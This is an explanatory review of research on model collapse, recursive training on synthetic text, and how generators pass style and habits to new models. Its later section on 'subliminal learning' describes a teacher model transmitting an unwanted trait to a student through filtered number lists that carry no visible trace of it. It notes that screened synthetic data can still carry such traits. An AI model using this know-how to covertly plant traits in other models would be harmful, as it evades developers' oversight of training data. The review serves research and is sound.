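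- **Finite samples.** A generated dataset has a limited size, so some rare things don't appear in it. The researchers consider this the main source of error.
- **Limited models.** A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps.
- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may miss the best settings even when the model could represent the data and there is plenty of it.

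Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases (the "tails" of the distribution), from late collapse, in which its output has little in common with the original data and is usually much less varied.

Researchers tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on a set of Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training text, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

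With no original text after the first round, the models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When every generation's training data included a random tenth of the original text, the damage was minor. This is the usual evidence that a little human text prevents much of the damage, but the two versions also differed in training length (five passes over the data without original text, ten with it), so the original text may not account for all of the improvement.

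More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a very high probability, so the text became more predictable. But there was also a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth-generation model with a long list of languages, and the ninth-generation model with jackrabbits whose tails came in different colours.

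The generation method probably made the results worse. The experiment used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, so it favours predictable text from the start. When the researchers penalised repetition to rule it out as the cause, perplexity doubled. The experiment also fine-tuned a small model, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

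### Two small examples

The effect of finite samples is easy to calculate. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. We then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and keep repeating these two steps.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, slightly closer to the numbers than the true mean does, so the variance comes out too low, by a factor of 99/100 on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is

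0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A typical run has a lower variance than this average, about 0.13, because a few lucky runs with a large variance pull the average up.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance stays at 1, yet the variance in a typical run falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, and a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction.

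The second example is about words. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a text, the chance that a sample of 1,000 words doesn't contain it is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that copies the frequencies in its sample will then give the word a probability of zero. It never writes the word, so no later model can learn it. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared, assuming every generation trains on 1,000 words from the previous one.

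| Expected uses in the first sample | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 18% | 82% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives a general rule that a word ten times as common takes about ten times as many generations to disappear. It also finds that the spread of a normal distribution vanishes after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, common words would therefore last a very long time, but a phrase that occurs five times is as likely to disappear as one that occurs five times in a small corpus.

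In real language models, a lost word can come back, because the models build words from smaller pieces and so give some probability to words they haven't seen. For the same reason, they can also produce words that never existed.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

In both examples, each generation discards all earlier data. In practice, existing web text stays available after a model is trained, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this setup with a loop that keeps the original data and adds each generation's output to it.

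After experiments with several kinds of model, they used linear regression to explain the results. With T examples per generation, d inputs and noise of variance σ², the first model has an expected error of

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that if each generation replaces the data, the nth model has an error of c × n, because every round adds the same amount of new noise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the proof to accumulating data, where the error is

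c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as much as the first batch's did and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first batch's. In an intermediate case, the dataset grows at the same rate but comes entirely from the latest model.

| Error relative to the first model | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
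|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit, as the paper was meant to show. But after 100 generations the developer has 100 times as much data and a worse model than at the start. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value, and ignoring all the synthetic data would have kept it at its starting value of 1. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation leads to a poorer final model than training on real data alone.

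For language models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data here is synthetic too. They pretrained a new model from scratch in each generation and measured its loss on original stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
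| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the earlier data harmed every model, and it did far more harm at a low temperature, which makes a generator avoid improbable words. A loss of 9.85 is a perplexity of about 19,000. Accumulating data worked slightly better than the regression theory predicts, since the loss fell.

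The amount of training probably explains the fall in loss. The fourth accumulated dataset is four times as large as the first, and these models made only one pass over their data, so later models trained for longer. Training on synthetic stories alone, in datasets of the same growing size, raised the loss to 2.18, which shows that the original stories matter. But the extra synthetic stories may not have been much use. In a version with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56, and three rounds of accumulation lowered it to 2.28. Making three passes over the original stories instead of one lowered it to 1.99.

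Average loss can also hide the disappearance of rare details. When the researchers ran the accumulating loop on photographs of faces, the error again rose slowly. The models kept producing both men and women but stopped producing details such as glasses.

Another problem is that training budgets don't grow as fast as the web might. If every generation adds as much text as the original corpus and the budget stays fixed, the tenth model trains on only a tenth of the original text. Kazdan and colleagues studied this case. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the loss appears to level off, though nobody had proved that it must. The reassuring studies have several authors in common, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

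The experiments also follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output, whereas the web collects output from many generators. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little research on the long-term effects of this mixing. A word that one generator has lost may survive in another's output, so mixing might slow the loss of rare cases. It wouldn't help much if the generators learned from the same crawls and have the same gaps.

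### When rare cases vanish

The loss of rare cases also affects how much a model gains from more data. In *A Tale of Tails* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues derived scaling laws for training on text that lacks these cases.

Suppose each example in a corpus is about one fact. The most common fact makes up 1/2 of the examples, the next 1/6, the next 1/12, and the ith 1/(i(i + 1)). A model learns a fact from a single example, and its error is the share of real examples about facts it hasn't learned. A generator has learned the 100 most common facts and never outputs the others, which make up about 1% of real examples.

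| Training examples | Error with real examples | Error with generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.009% | 1.0% |

With 10,000 examples, real and generated data are almost equally good, so a small experiment would reveal little wrong with the generator. With a million, the model trained on real data has one-eleventh the error. Adding 10,000 real examples to a million generated ones lowers the error only to about 0.75%, while adding a million real ones lowers it to 0.09%, the same as training on those real examples alone.

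*A Tale of Tails* reaches a similar conclusion, according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary. The scaling law changes abruptly depending on how the amount of real data compares with the missing part of the tail. Enough real data restores the normal improvement, but no amount of purely synthetic data does. In *Strong Model Collapse*, by some of the same researchers, the loss levels off because the generator gives wrong answers, whereas in *A Tale of Tails* the generator only has to leave things out for this to happen.

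This also matters for rephrased text, but less, because a rewrite starts from a human page and can include facts the generator would never have produced on its own. If rare facts disappear from such a corpus, the more likely cause is that loose paraphrases drop key points.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, often more than one in the same paper. They also forecast what will happen to models pretrained on web text. They assume that compute, data quantity and data quality will keep increasing, and that synthetic text will accumulate alongside human text while the human share declines.

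| What counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average loss | Won't happen |
| Any rise in average loss compared with real data alone | No separate forecast |
| Average loss that grows without limit | Won't happen |
| Variety that shrinks to nothing | Some variety will go, but total collapse is too slow to matter |
| A change in the scaling law | May happen |
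| Whole categories of data that disappear or blur together | Some will, number and speed unclear |
| Rare cases that disappear | Some will, number and speed unclear |
| Invented content that the real data never contained | No separate forecast |

Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on accumulating data, and the error doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation prevents collapse, since the error did not keep rising.

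Schaeffer and colleagues find the same problem in the preprint of the *Nature* paper. Its theorem about normal distributions shows that the fitted distribution drifts infinitely far from the original on average. The preprint defines collapse as the loss of rare cases and the merging of categories, but the infinite distance comes from the mean, which wanders a little further in each generation. They also note that perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The strange new text in later generations fits only the last definition in the table.

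Researchers still had no common definition of collapse in December 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). Until they agree on one, the useful question about any study is what got worse and by how much.

Most of the forecast seems right. The frightening results come mainly from loops that discard all human text, which developers don't do. The argument about timescales is weaker because it concerns total collapse, where only a single outcome remains. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with a quadrillion tokens of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. In the word example, though, most words with one expected use were gone within ten generations, long before the common words were affected.

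Unfortunately, the forecast also leaves out false claims that one model generates and the next learns as fact. These errors seem at least as likely on the real web as a loss of variety.

### When synthetic examples look like real ones

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation experiments add no new human data after the first round. People keep writing on the web, but a developer can't always tell their text from a model's. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google Research, studies this case. In each round, a share α of the new data comes from the latest model and the rest is natural, and the two are mixed together unlabeled.

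They began with the simplest possible task, estimating an average from all the data so far. If α is at most one half, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of rounds, as it would with purely natural data, apart from a constant factor. Above one half it falls more slowly, roughly as

error ∝ 1 / t^(2(1 − α))

where t is the number of rounds. To halve the error, a developer needs twice as many rounds when half the new data is synthetic, 4 times as many at 75%, and 32 times as many at 90%. Learning stops completely only at 100%. A steady supply of human data, even a small one, therefore does what accumulation alone can't.

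In classification, however, the standard method of choosing the rule that best fits all the labelled examples can fail permanently, as Amin and colleagues showed with a constructed case. They assume a rare kind of example that makes up 1/n of the data, with n examples in each round. The chance that the first round contains none is about 37%, just as for the rare word. The model then has to guess the label. If it guesses wrong, it attaches the wrong label to such examples in later rounds, while real examples of that kind carry the correct one.

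As long as wrong labels outnumber right ones, the best-fitting rule repeats the mistake. The right labels eventually catch up if α, the synthetic share of new data, is below one half, but they may never do so if it is above. The number of wrong labels minus the number of right ones behaves like a random walk that steps up with probability α. The chance that this walk goes up at the first step and never returns to zero is 2α − 1, which is 20% when 60% of the new data is synthetic and 50% when 75% is.

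With 1,000 examples per round and α at 75%, the theorem guarantees a lasting error of only about 1 in 16,000 on average. The case is also artificial, because the model learns nothing about the rare example from similar ones. But rare facts and names are a bit like that, since a model can't work out what a village calls its own kind of loaf from what it has learned about bread in general.

Amin and colleagues describe two methods that do converge to the right answer for any α below 100%. The first occasionally releases a model that guesses at random. The wrong labels from those rounds are ordinary noise, which standard methods can handle. However, no company would deliberately release such a model.

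In the second, the developer still has the previous model and can check each label against that model's answer. If the two differ, the label must have come from real data. The new model learns from these disagreements where its predecessor was wrong. A developer could try something similar with text by giving extra weight to pages to which its previous model assigned low probability, although many of those would be junk. The proof assumes that all the synthetic data comes from one known model, and it does not account for the computation required.

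Estimates of AI writing on the web put the synthetic share well below one half for crawled pages overall and at about one half for new English articles. The threshold comes from a very simple model, so it shouldn't serve as a warning level for the web. But it suggests that the synthetic share could matter more within a narrow topic or a small language than across the whole corpus.

### Selecting and checking the output

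In most of these loops, everything a model generates goes straight into the next training set, but developers can check the output first. Amin and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, write that careful selection may reduce the risk of collapse or even turn synthetic data into an advantage. They cite a 2024 paper by Feng and colleagues, who make the stronger claim in its title that scaling up with synthesized data "requires verification".

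Checking a model's output before training on it can greatly improve the training data. Suppose that 70% of a generator's maths solutions are correct, and that a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 solutions, it accepts 665 correct and 30 wrong, so 96% of the accepted set is correct. The next model therefore learns from better answers than its predecessor usually gave. This works even if the checker can't solve the problems itself, as long as it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

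Checking model output before training on it adds new information from a calculator, a test program or a person. This works best for mathematics and computer code, where checking is quick. For an encyclopedia article, someone has to look up the facts, which may take longer than writing the article.

Checking cannot restore missing cases, because a checker can only choose from what the generator produced. It can even speed up the loss. Many developers select text with a quality classifier, and if the classifier prefers standard prose, each round will remove more slang and dialect. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ordinary web filtering. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a list of about 400, which excluded much abusive text but also pages by people who had reclaimed a slur.

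Another proposal, by Zhu and colleagues, is to have a model edit parts of human text instead of writing whole documents. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof behind it holds only if the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion in each generation, and that the number fell only slightly in an experiment with GPT-2. The idea is still sensible because a lightly edited page keeps most of what its author wrote, but the proof doesn't cover realistic use.

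### The translation loop in small languages

A damaging loop seems most likely in small languages. Someone uses a program to translate English pages into Maltese, for example. A crawler collects the translations, and developers train the next translation program on them, along with whatever Maltese text people have written.

Wikipedia matters here because in some languages it makes up much of the available text. In *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (March 2026), Holwerda quoted a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia's editors had restricted several contributors. The contributors were paid to translate articles with AI, and editors found errors in the translations that weren't in the originals. Holwerda, a professional translator for more than 15 years, blames the belief that translation is just substituting words. The restrictions show that editors catch such errors, but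 a small Wikipedia presumably has few people to look for them.

Suppose a translation program's training text lacks a small language's word for sourdough, so the program writes the equivalent of "sour bread". Fifty translated recipes now contain "sour bread", and two pages by local bakers contain the proper word. The next program, trained on all 52 texts, will probably use "sour bread" too. Amin and colleagues constructed a very similar case, in which a model guesses a rare item wrongly and the wrong examples outnumber the right ones.

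Every translation in this loop starts from an English page, so the facts don't pass through generation after generation of the same model, as they do in the *Nature* paper. The text is therefore unlikely to drift from church towers to jackrabbits, as it did there. The damage should build up mainly in the language, as native words and idioms give way to whatever the translation program uses. If English pages are increasingly machine-written, the content could deteriorate too, but more slowly.

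Three things make the loop stronger in small languages, and the first is the higher proportion of translated text. If a later crawl collected the Maltese text of both MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 3.0 and lost the labels, more than 99% of its Maltese text would be translated.

Developers use LASER to find sentence pairs for training translation programs. Because LASER gives higher scores to machine translations, a developer who keeps only the closest matches will discard free and idiomatic human translations first.

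The third is grammar. Jarvis and colleagues point out that languages such as Turkish and Swahili build long words out of many parts. Each full form is therefore rarer than a typical English word, and rare words disappeared first in the counting example. Splitting words into tokens reduces this problem because the parts are more common than the whole word, but how much it helps depends on where the words are split.

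Jarvis and colleagues also have a good answer to the argument about timescales. The estimate of trillions of generations applies to languages with abundant text, and the time shrinks in proportion to the corpus. They expect the synthetic share to grow faster in small languages, because the amount of AI writing will depend on how many people speak the language, while the amount of human writing online depends more on money and access. Detectors find a higher share of AI writing in English, which doesn't fit this prediction, but that share excludes most machine translation, the kind of synthetic text to which small languages are most exposed.

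The researchers' own experiment adds little. They measured GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several languages. When they added sentences generated by the model, the distributions moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap. But a model's own output nearly always has low perplexity under that model, so adding it would shift the distribution even if no later model got worse. GPT-2 was also trained mostly on English, and the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which are not small languages. The researchers call the result preliminary and offer it only as support for their position.

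Repeated training may also have a more hopeful outcome. In experiments where people learn an artificial language from one another, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn over the generations. It can also lose useful distinctions unless something forces speakers to keep them. In daily life, people keep the distinctions they need, such as the names for different breads when they shop. A translation program trained on web pages is under that pressure only if speakers keep writing in the language, correcting the program's output and complaining about its mistakes.

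A direct test would be fairly cheap for one small language. Researchers could train a translation model, use its output to train the next one, and continue for five or ten generations. They could do this once with translations only and once with a fixed share of native text in every generation. After each generation, they could count how many words from a good dictionary the model still uses and ask native speakers to mark phrases that nobody would say. The native text has to come from people and is easiest to find in archives from before machine translation became common.

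## How a generator's style and habits pass to the new model

A generator's habits can reach a new model in one round of training, although repeated training can take many rounds to remove a word. Some of this transfer is inheritance, in which the new model repeats a habit about as often as it occurs in the training text. The rest is amplification, in which the new model shows a preference more strongly than the training text does because of how developers sample from the model or train it further.

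### Inheritance

Suppose that a stock phrase occurs once per 10,000 words in human text and 30 times in a generator's text. If p is the synthetic share of the corpus, then

uses per 10,000 words = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 30

Suppose human writers use a phrase once in a given amount of text and a generator uses it 30 times. If generated text makes up 10% of a corpus, the phrase appears an average of 3.9 times in the same amount of text, and about three-quarters of those uses come from the generator. At a 40% share, the average rises to 12.6. A language model gets its lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its corpus, so it will write the phrase at roughly the corpus rate.

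These are averages, and a model also learns which kinds of text tend to contain the phrase. When it continues a forum post, it may use the phrase as rarely as people do, but in a tidy explanation it may use it nearly as often as the generator did. Chatbots mostly write tidy explanations, so their users could see the phrase more often than the average suggests.

An inherited habit fades if human text stays in the mix. Suppose the new model, with its 12.6 uses, writes 40% of the next corpus, and humans, with 1 use, write the rest. The corpus rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 12.6 = 5.6, and after another round with the same mix it is 2.9. If a habit keeps growing from one model to the next, inheritance can't be the only cause.

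### Temperature and amplification

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one at random. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the likeliest tokens, which makes the text more predictable, and higher temperatures raise the probability of unlikely ones. Developers often generate training text at temperatures below 1. For example, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used 0.7 in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*.

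Suppose a model prefers "crucial" to "important" by 60 to 40. At a temperature of 0.5 it writes "crucial" with probability

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%

A second model trained on this output will give "crucial" a probability of 69% and the alternative 31%. Sampled in the same way, it will write "crucial" 84% of the time, and a third model trained on its output and sampled the same way will write it 96% of the time.

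Human text slows this down and limits how far it goes. If generated text makes up only 30% of each corpus and human writers still choose "crucial" 60% of the time, the word's share in the model's output settles at about 78%. Further rounds of training on the same mix don't bring it down to the human rate.

### What generated text looks like

Schaffelder and Gatt had 12 models answer questions from Dolly, a collection of questions with human answers. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and shared more word sequences with one another. On a scale where 100 means no overlap, human answers scored 89 and generated ones 80. Differences in meaning were much smaller. The researchers also fitted a standard formula for the growth of vocabulary,

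V(n) = K × n^β

where V is the number of distinct words in a text of n words, and K and β are constants. Vocabulary grew more slowly in the generated text, so the gap widens as a corpus gets larger.

Generated text can have a varied vocabulary that still differs from that of human writers. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and found that the models differed from people on all six measures used. GPT-4.5 had a more varied vocabulary than the older models but was less like the human writers. A developer who checks only whether the vocabulary is large enough could therefore fail to notice that it is unnatural.

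Sentence openings are more clearly repetitive. *EPSVec* (2026) counted the distinct three-word openings in real and generated film reviews. Models trained to follow instructions used far fewer than people did, and new openings became rarer as the models wrote more reviews. A model acting as judge still rated the generated reviews higher for quality.

Generators also differ in formatting. Niklaus and colleagues sampled 1,000 maths rewrites and found that all of Qwen 3's had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on text from generators with more rigid formatting tended to score lower on benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.29).

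### Does the new model write the same way?

The clearest measurements come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on synthetic text largely replaced the models' own style with that of the text. Before this fine-tuning, a classifier trained to tell which of two models had written an answer was right 96.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after both models were fine-tuned on the same synthetic dataset. When they were fine-tuned on different synthetic datasets, it was right 98.9% of the time.

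The transfer isn't always so strong. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on synthetic examples of how to counter biased thinking. In its answers, 7.0% of five-word sequences also occurred in the training text, compared with 5.3% for the original model. The fine-tuned model also didn't copy the examples' numbered steps. But the test used only 50 prompts, and the researchers removed the most formulaic phrases before counting.

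There is less evidence from pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues compared six families of generators and DatologyAI compared four, but both judged the trained models by benchmark scores. In DatologyAI's comparison, the choice of generator made little difference to the scores, which were 3.4 to 4.4 points higher than with unfiltered web text. Benchmark scores don't measure whether the new model has picked up its generator's habitual phrases.

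*Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares small models pretrained on educational web pages with models pretrained on simplified versions of those pages. Less varied words and sentence structures did no harm once the models were fine-tuned for a task, but they lowered scores on questions the models had to answer without examples. The differences were small. For the smallest model, they were at most 1.4 points, and the simplified text led to a higher score on one of four tests.

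The best pretraining evidence on writing style comes from studies of translated text. Idahl and colleagues' Swedish models wrote more fluently when a better system had translated their training text, and Kunz found traces of the source language in what models learned. A generator's style therefore seems to survive pretraining, but nobody in these studies counted how often a pretrained model reuses its generator's phrases. Niklaus and colleagues have released their rewrites, so another team could train two models on text from different generators and run a classifier on their output.

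### Habits added after pretraining

A chatbot's style also comes from training after pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then use preference training to make it more likely to produce answers that people or other models prefer. Many finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how each stage of post-training changes the variety of a model's answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from every stage, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the changes as a percentage of the variety in the base model, which had only been pretrained.

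| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, fine-tuned on text by two generators | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on text from many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

After pretraining, the model's output was far more varied than what users of the finished chatbots see. Fine-tuning on text from only two generators reduced that variety more than any other single stage, which fits the idea that training on few sources makes a model's output less varied. But the comparison is imperfect because the developers fine-tuned Instruct from the already fine-tuned Think model, so the broader data partly restored variety that the model had lost.

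Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers add variety too. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on one of the programming tests. In story writing, variety of wording more than tripled while variety of meaning fell by 63%, so word counts would not have shown the loss. A model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a reader who sees only one story may be happy with it.

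*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data, and tends to bring it closer to that of the training examples. Preference training has a worse record of preserving variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it turned a majority preference into near-total dominance. In that case, the raters' taste had the amplifying effect that a low sampling temperature has elsewhere.

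Post-training can also change small habits quickly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of DeepSeek's model trained only by reinforcement learning tended to reason as "we" or without a pronoun. The final version, which was first trained on a small set of examples written in the first person, used "I" more often. DeepSeek chose this style because users found it more engaging.

Most generators are finished chatbots, because base models follow instructions poorly. Habits from a generator's preference training can therefore enter the next model's pretraining corpus, where they look like ordinary English. The next model's developer then adds another round of preference training.

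### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name the wrong company when asked who developed them. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts meant to confuse models about their identity, most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A base model has no fixed identity. It continues "I am a language model trained by" with whatever name usually follows such words in its corpus, which in recent web text is probably a famous company. Developers correct this in fine-tuning, which takes little data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that only 220 of the 940,000 fine-tuning prompts for Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, were about its identity, but these were enough to make it sometimes claim that Ai2 had built other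 companies' models too. Presumably a few hundred stray answers from another chatbot could teach a model the wrong name just as easily.

Even leading developers' models can be confused about which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest which version of Claude it was. The model became confused when they used the API, which leaves out the website's standing instructions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar trouble. Because the question supplied the wrong name, the confusion is weak evidence about what the models were trained on.

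*DeepSeek-R1* describes the 14.8-trillion-token pretraining corpus of DeepSeek-V3 as ordinary web pages and e-books with no synthetic data added. But some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and DeepSeek acknowledges that its model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies intentionally including OpenAI's output in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

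This is a plausible explanation for why a model would call itself ChatGPT. It can't settle whether anyone deliberately copied OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek doesn't say how many pages there were or list the sites, and outsiders can't inspect the corpus. DeepSeek's denial also covers only pretraining, and a developer could use another model's answers at a later stage.

A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence that copying took place. A correct name doesn't clear a developer either, since 220 prompts can teach a model what to call itself. Style is also weak evidence. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier trained without answers from Grok, xAI's model, assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. But the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, and ChatGPT may simply have the most typical chatbot style. A developer can also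 copy abilities without the style. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from its own R1 model to V3 while controlling the length and style of V3's answers. Records of where the training data came from would be much better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

### When a model learns from its own text

Generated text can be more useful to some models than to others. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small base models write text without a prompt. They then trained models on about 5 million tokens of it, making 40 passes through the text.

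Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, maths and code after training on text it had generated, although one of its maths gains soon faded. Llama-3.2-1B, trained the same way on its own text, improved only on some multiple-choice tests and got worse at code. Training Qwen on an equal amount of ordinary text didn't produce the same gains, but that text was multilingual, so it is a weak comparison for English tests.

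The researchers next gave the Qwen model text from other generators. Its own text worked best, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training, helped less, and text from Llama often did harm. Qwen's text didn't help the Llama model more than Llama's own text did, so these results weren't due to Qwen writing better text in general.

How predictable the text was doesn't explain the difference either. At a temperature of 1.25, the Qwen model had an average loss of 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on Llama's, yet only its own text helped. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 8,000 to 9,000, so much of this text must have been close to gibberish and can hardly have taught the model new facts. Alemohammad and colleagues plausibly suggest that training on it brings out abilities the model already had, but they didn't measure how the training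 changed the model internally.

The same method also made models less likely to reproduce their pretraining data. Before training on its own output, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could complete about 540 of the researchers' text passages word for word. Afterward, it could complete about 34, and its benchmark scores rose slightly.

These results all come from further training of small existing models. In the pretraining experiments by Niklaus and colleagues and DatologyAI, rewrites by several unrelated generators worked well. The two sets of results are compatible because a new model starts from random settings, with no earlier training for the text to match, and because rewrites contain facts from real pages. But a developer shouldn't choose a generator for continued pretraining based on experiments that started from scratch.

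### Traits that don't show in the text

Besides style, a generator can pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as **subliminal learning**. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. Afterwards, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

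Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer largely requires teacher and student to start from the same base model. Their explanation is that training on the teacher's output makes a student with the same starting weights more like the teacher overall, including in traits unrelated to the numbers.

Later experiments mostly support the condition, though it isn't absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), after training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo used small base models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student were the same model,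 97% of the students preferred the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% of the students did, typically by less than one point.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, or tested the student with different standing instructions. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, so the add-on isn't strictly necessary.

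Number lists are unusual training text, and prose may be a bigger concern for pretraining. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose, so screened synthetic data can still carry unwanted traits.

Developers can also pass on values deliberately. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) continued training a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. However, the model trained on documents received about 27 times as many relevant tokens, and its lead disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Ordinary post-training may therefore remove some inherited traits.

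### Remedies for uniform style

The most obvious remedy is to use several generators, but the direct evidence for it comes from fine-tuning. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from itself, from four models of similar size, or from people. They then used the original Llama's perplexity to measure how predictable the fine-tuned models' answers were.

| Fine-tuning text | Perplexity of the model's answers |
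|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| Llama's own answers | 1.26 |
| Answers from four models | 1.38 |
| Human answers | 2.68 |

Text from four models widened the range of answers slightly, closing only about 6% of the gap between the original model and the one trained on human answers. It also made the model better at predicting human text. This small benefit may not come from mixing generators, because the single generator was always Llama itself. Text from any one other model might have worked as well.

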